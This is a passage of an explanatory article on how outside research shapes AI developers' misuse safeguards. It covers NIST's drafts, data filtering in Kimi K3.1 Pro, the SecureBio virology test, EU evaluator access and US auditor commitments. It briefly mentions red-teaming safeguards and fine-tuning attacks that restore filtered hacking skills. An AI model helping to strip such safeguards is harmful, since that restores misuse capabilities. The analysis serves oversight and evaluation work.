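Some changes in NIST's second draft weakened the role of outside experts. In the first draft, in July 2024, NIST told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. By January 2025, independence was only one factor to consider. NIST also dropped its recommendation that developers share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could disclose failings publicly, and instead suggested sharing it with other developers and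 companies that use the model. In its second comment, CDT asked NIST to explicitly recommend independent experts for threat profiles and capability tests as well as red teams.

### The draft's present status

NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and has not published a final version. Werner (2024) reported in a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that the project was still active in August 2025. Requests from the second round therefore remain unanswered, including a proposal from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology for a new practice under which developers would study the misuse their systems had missed and why their responses had failed.

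NIST wrote the draft partly to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre took its present name, CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

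The centre's mission has also changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It still helps write guidelines, but it also compares American models with foreign ones and represents US interests against foreign regulation that the government considers unnecessary. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. It isn't clear who would finish AI 800-1.

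NIST has since written mostly about measurement:

- AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.
- AI 800-3 is about the statistics of benchmark results. NIST argues in it that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results.
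- AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe how organisations monitor AI after release.
- SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift from November 2026, is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST).

Researchers can therefore contribute a new benchmark or uplift study to a current NIST document, but they can contribute a new safeguard only to the misuse guideline, which has stalled.

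Outsiders may also find it harder to trace their influence on the newer documents. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although people can request them under public records law and researchers can publish their own. For example, Princeton University's published *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Four months later NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, referred readers to work by Rabanser and colleagues on the same subject, which appears to be the Princeton research. The network cited it because agent tests raise extra problems that its own document doesn't cover. The citation will help people find the work, but the work hardly shaped the network's recommendations. The network's document also leaves out tests of safeguards.

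### From research on data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers were filtering dangerous material out of training data before outsiders had shown how well it worked. NIST listed filtering as a possible safeguard in July 2024 and cited Thiel's 2023 study of abuse images in a public dataset. OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss, published in early August 2025, that it had removed hazardous biological material with filters it had already used for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. O'Brien and colleagues released "Deep Ignorance" a few days later, so OpenAI can't have taken the idea from the finished paper. Anthropic published its own filtering experiments that month.

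O'Brien and colleagues found evidence that filtering can withstand fine-tuning, which matters most to developers of open-weight models. They also released their models for others to test.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

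The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still completed 81% of tasks, about nine-tenths as many as without the filter. Filtering had a far greater effect on biology in "Deep Ignorance", probably in part because hacking overlaps more with ordinary skills such as writing and debugging software. The rise from 33% to 81% shows that other improvements can easily outweigh a filter.

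Moonshot's filtering resembles the outside research and came late enough to have been influenced by it, but the company could also have learned from other developers, who had been filtering for at least two years. The evidence of influence would be stronger if Moonshot had cited a paper or reused published code.

The scores also don't show whether the protection lasts. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders can now fine-tune the model on hacking material and measure how quickly it regains the missing 9.5 points. This would test filtering on a far larger model than O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train.

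### A virology test in developers' system cards

Companies' use of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is much easier to trace. SecureBio and its partners published the test in April 2025. That month, OpenAI reported results on SecureBio's virology questions in the system card for o3, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 in May. In August, xAI's model card for Grok 4 included scores on the test and on WMDP, another outside benchmark. By December 2026, SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and publishing its own report.

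Developers cite the virology test by name, which shows that it influences what they measure, but its influence on their decisions is harder to establish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, saying it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The virology score was only part of the evidence, because Anthropic had run many biology tests, including an uplift trial. A developer could make the score's influence clear by stating in advance what it would do at a given score.

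The test probably spread quickly because developers could run it in hours, it came with a score for human experts, and few developers employed enough virologists to write their own. It also didn't require them to change the model. Adopting a safeguard requires much more of a developer, which may be why outside tests appear in system cards more often than outside safeguards do.

### Independent evaluation under the EU code

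Results from tests like SecureBio's appear in system cards because developers choose to run the tests. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

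Under that chapter, a developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to its own testers, for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A developer can skip outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

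The code also gives outsiders a role after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and his co-authors asked for in 2024, and it covers much of the access that developers otherwise grant at their discretion.

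How much this helps depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators a developer must admit, and developers publish their own criteria for choosing among applicants. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and good information security, which a large nonprofit can demonstrate more easily than a small university group. The exception for similar models could also exempt a long series of updates. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026, so its early decisions will probably settle what counts as adequate.

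### The White House commitments

The American commitments are less detailed. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

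The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before anyone has set the standards. The first audits may simply check whether each company follows its own rules. Each developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, which raises the same doubts about independence as other evaluation contracts. Academics are unlikely to win many of these contracts, because an audit needs staff who can work to a company's timetable. They could still supply the auditors with tests and methods, and the standards due in January are a chance to get all six companies to accept them at once.

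### Why developers leave much research unused

Model size is a common obstacle. A developer whose model is hundreds of times larger than the ones in an outside study can't assume that the same filter would work as well or leave the same abilities intact. The developer also has good reason to wait for other researchers to test a new safeguard, because TAR and RepNoise failed quickly when others attacked them.

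The cost of testing can be an obstacle even for a cheap safeguard such as O'Brien and colleagues' filter, because a developer has to pay for a second training run without the filter to find out what it removed. Adoption can also be slow, because a developer can filter only the text for its next training run. If a paper comes out a month after a large run begins, the model may be on sale for a year before its successor can use the result.

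Developers also need to know how a safeguard would affect ordinary users, but academic tests are usually too small to show this. If a university group tries a new classifier on 1,000 harmless requests and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that would mean up to 300,000 wrongful refusals. To lower that limit to 10,000, the group would need to test about 30,000 varied requests without a false alarm, and the requests would have to resemble what customers ask.

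Outsiders can't easily collect such requests, because the developers hold the records. Outside researchers may also spend a year on an attack that criminals seldom use, while the developer struggles with one that nobody outside has seen. Part of the problem is technical, and OpenMined, the nonprofit that signed a research agreement with NIST, develops software that lets outsiders analyze data they can't see, though the developer still has to approve each analysis.

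Competition also discourages adoption. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points on a test that customers might use to compare models. If only one company adds a safeguard that lowers test scores, it may lose business to competitors, which is an argument for including well-tested safeguards in shared standards.

### What researchers can supply

NIST lists the records that could show whether a developer carried out each practice. A researcher who provides results in that form saves the developer work and makes the limits of the evidence easier to see. For the three objectives that NIST recommends to academics, the match looks like this:

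| Practice in the second draft | What NIST asks the developer to record | What a researcher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Anticipate abilities | The existing models used for comparison, and how the new one should differ | Results for several sizes or generations of a model, with exact versions and dates |
| 1.2 Create threat profiles | The profiles, why they cover enough, and a plan for updates | A complete profile, the cases considered and rejected, and the evidence that would change it |
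| 1.3 Assess risk | An assessment for each profile, and how earlier predictions turned out | Estimates with ranges, a baseline without the model, and a score for past forecasts |
| 4.1 Test abilities | The tasks, results, sample data, a method others can repeat, and how the tasks relate to misuse | Prompts, settings, grading rules, human scores, the treatment of refusals, and a private set of questions |
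| 4.2 Red-team safeguards | The team's goal, skills, time, resources and access, and how well it did | The same details, plus the number of attempts and the worst result |
| 5.1 Add safeguards | The safeguards and the evidence that they work | Code, computing cost, results under attack, and effects on harmless requests |
| 5.2 Assess remaining risk | The access each release gives, and the misuse risk that comes with it | The kinds of access under which the safeguard still works |
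| 5.3 Decide on release | Why the developer judged the risk acceptable | An estimate of how far the safeguard lowers the risk, with its assumptions |

For a new data filter, the most useful package would probably include its code, the share of text it removes, and results at three or more model sizes. The researchers should also report the most damaging fine-tuning attack they found and how the model did on specialist questions from working scientists. If the filter's effect grows steadily from the smallest model to the largest, a developer has some basis for predicting its effect at full scale, and may be able to check the prediction with one medium-sized training run before committing to a large one.
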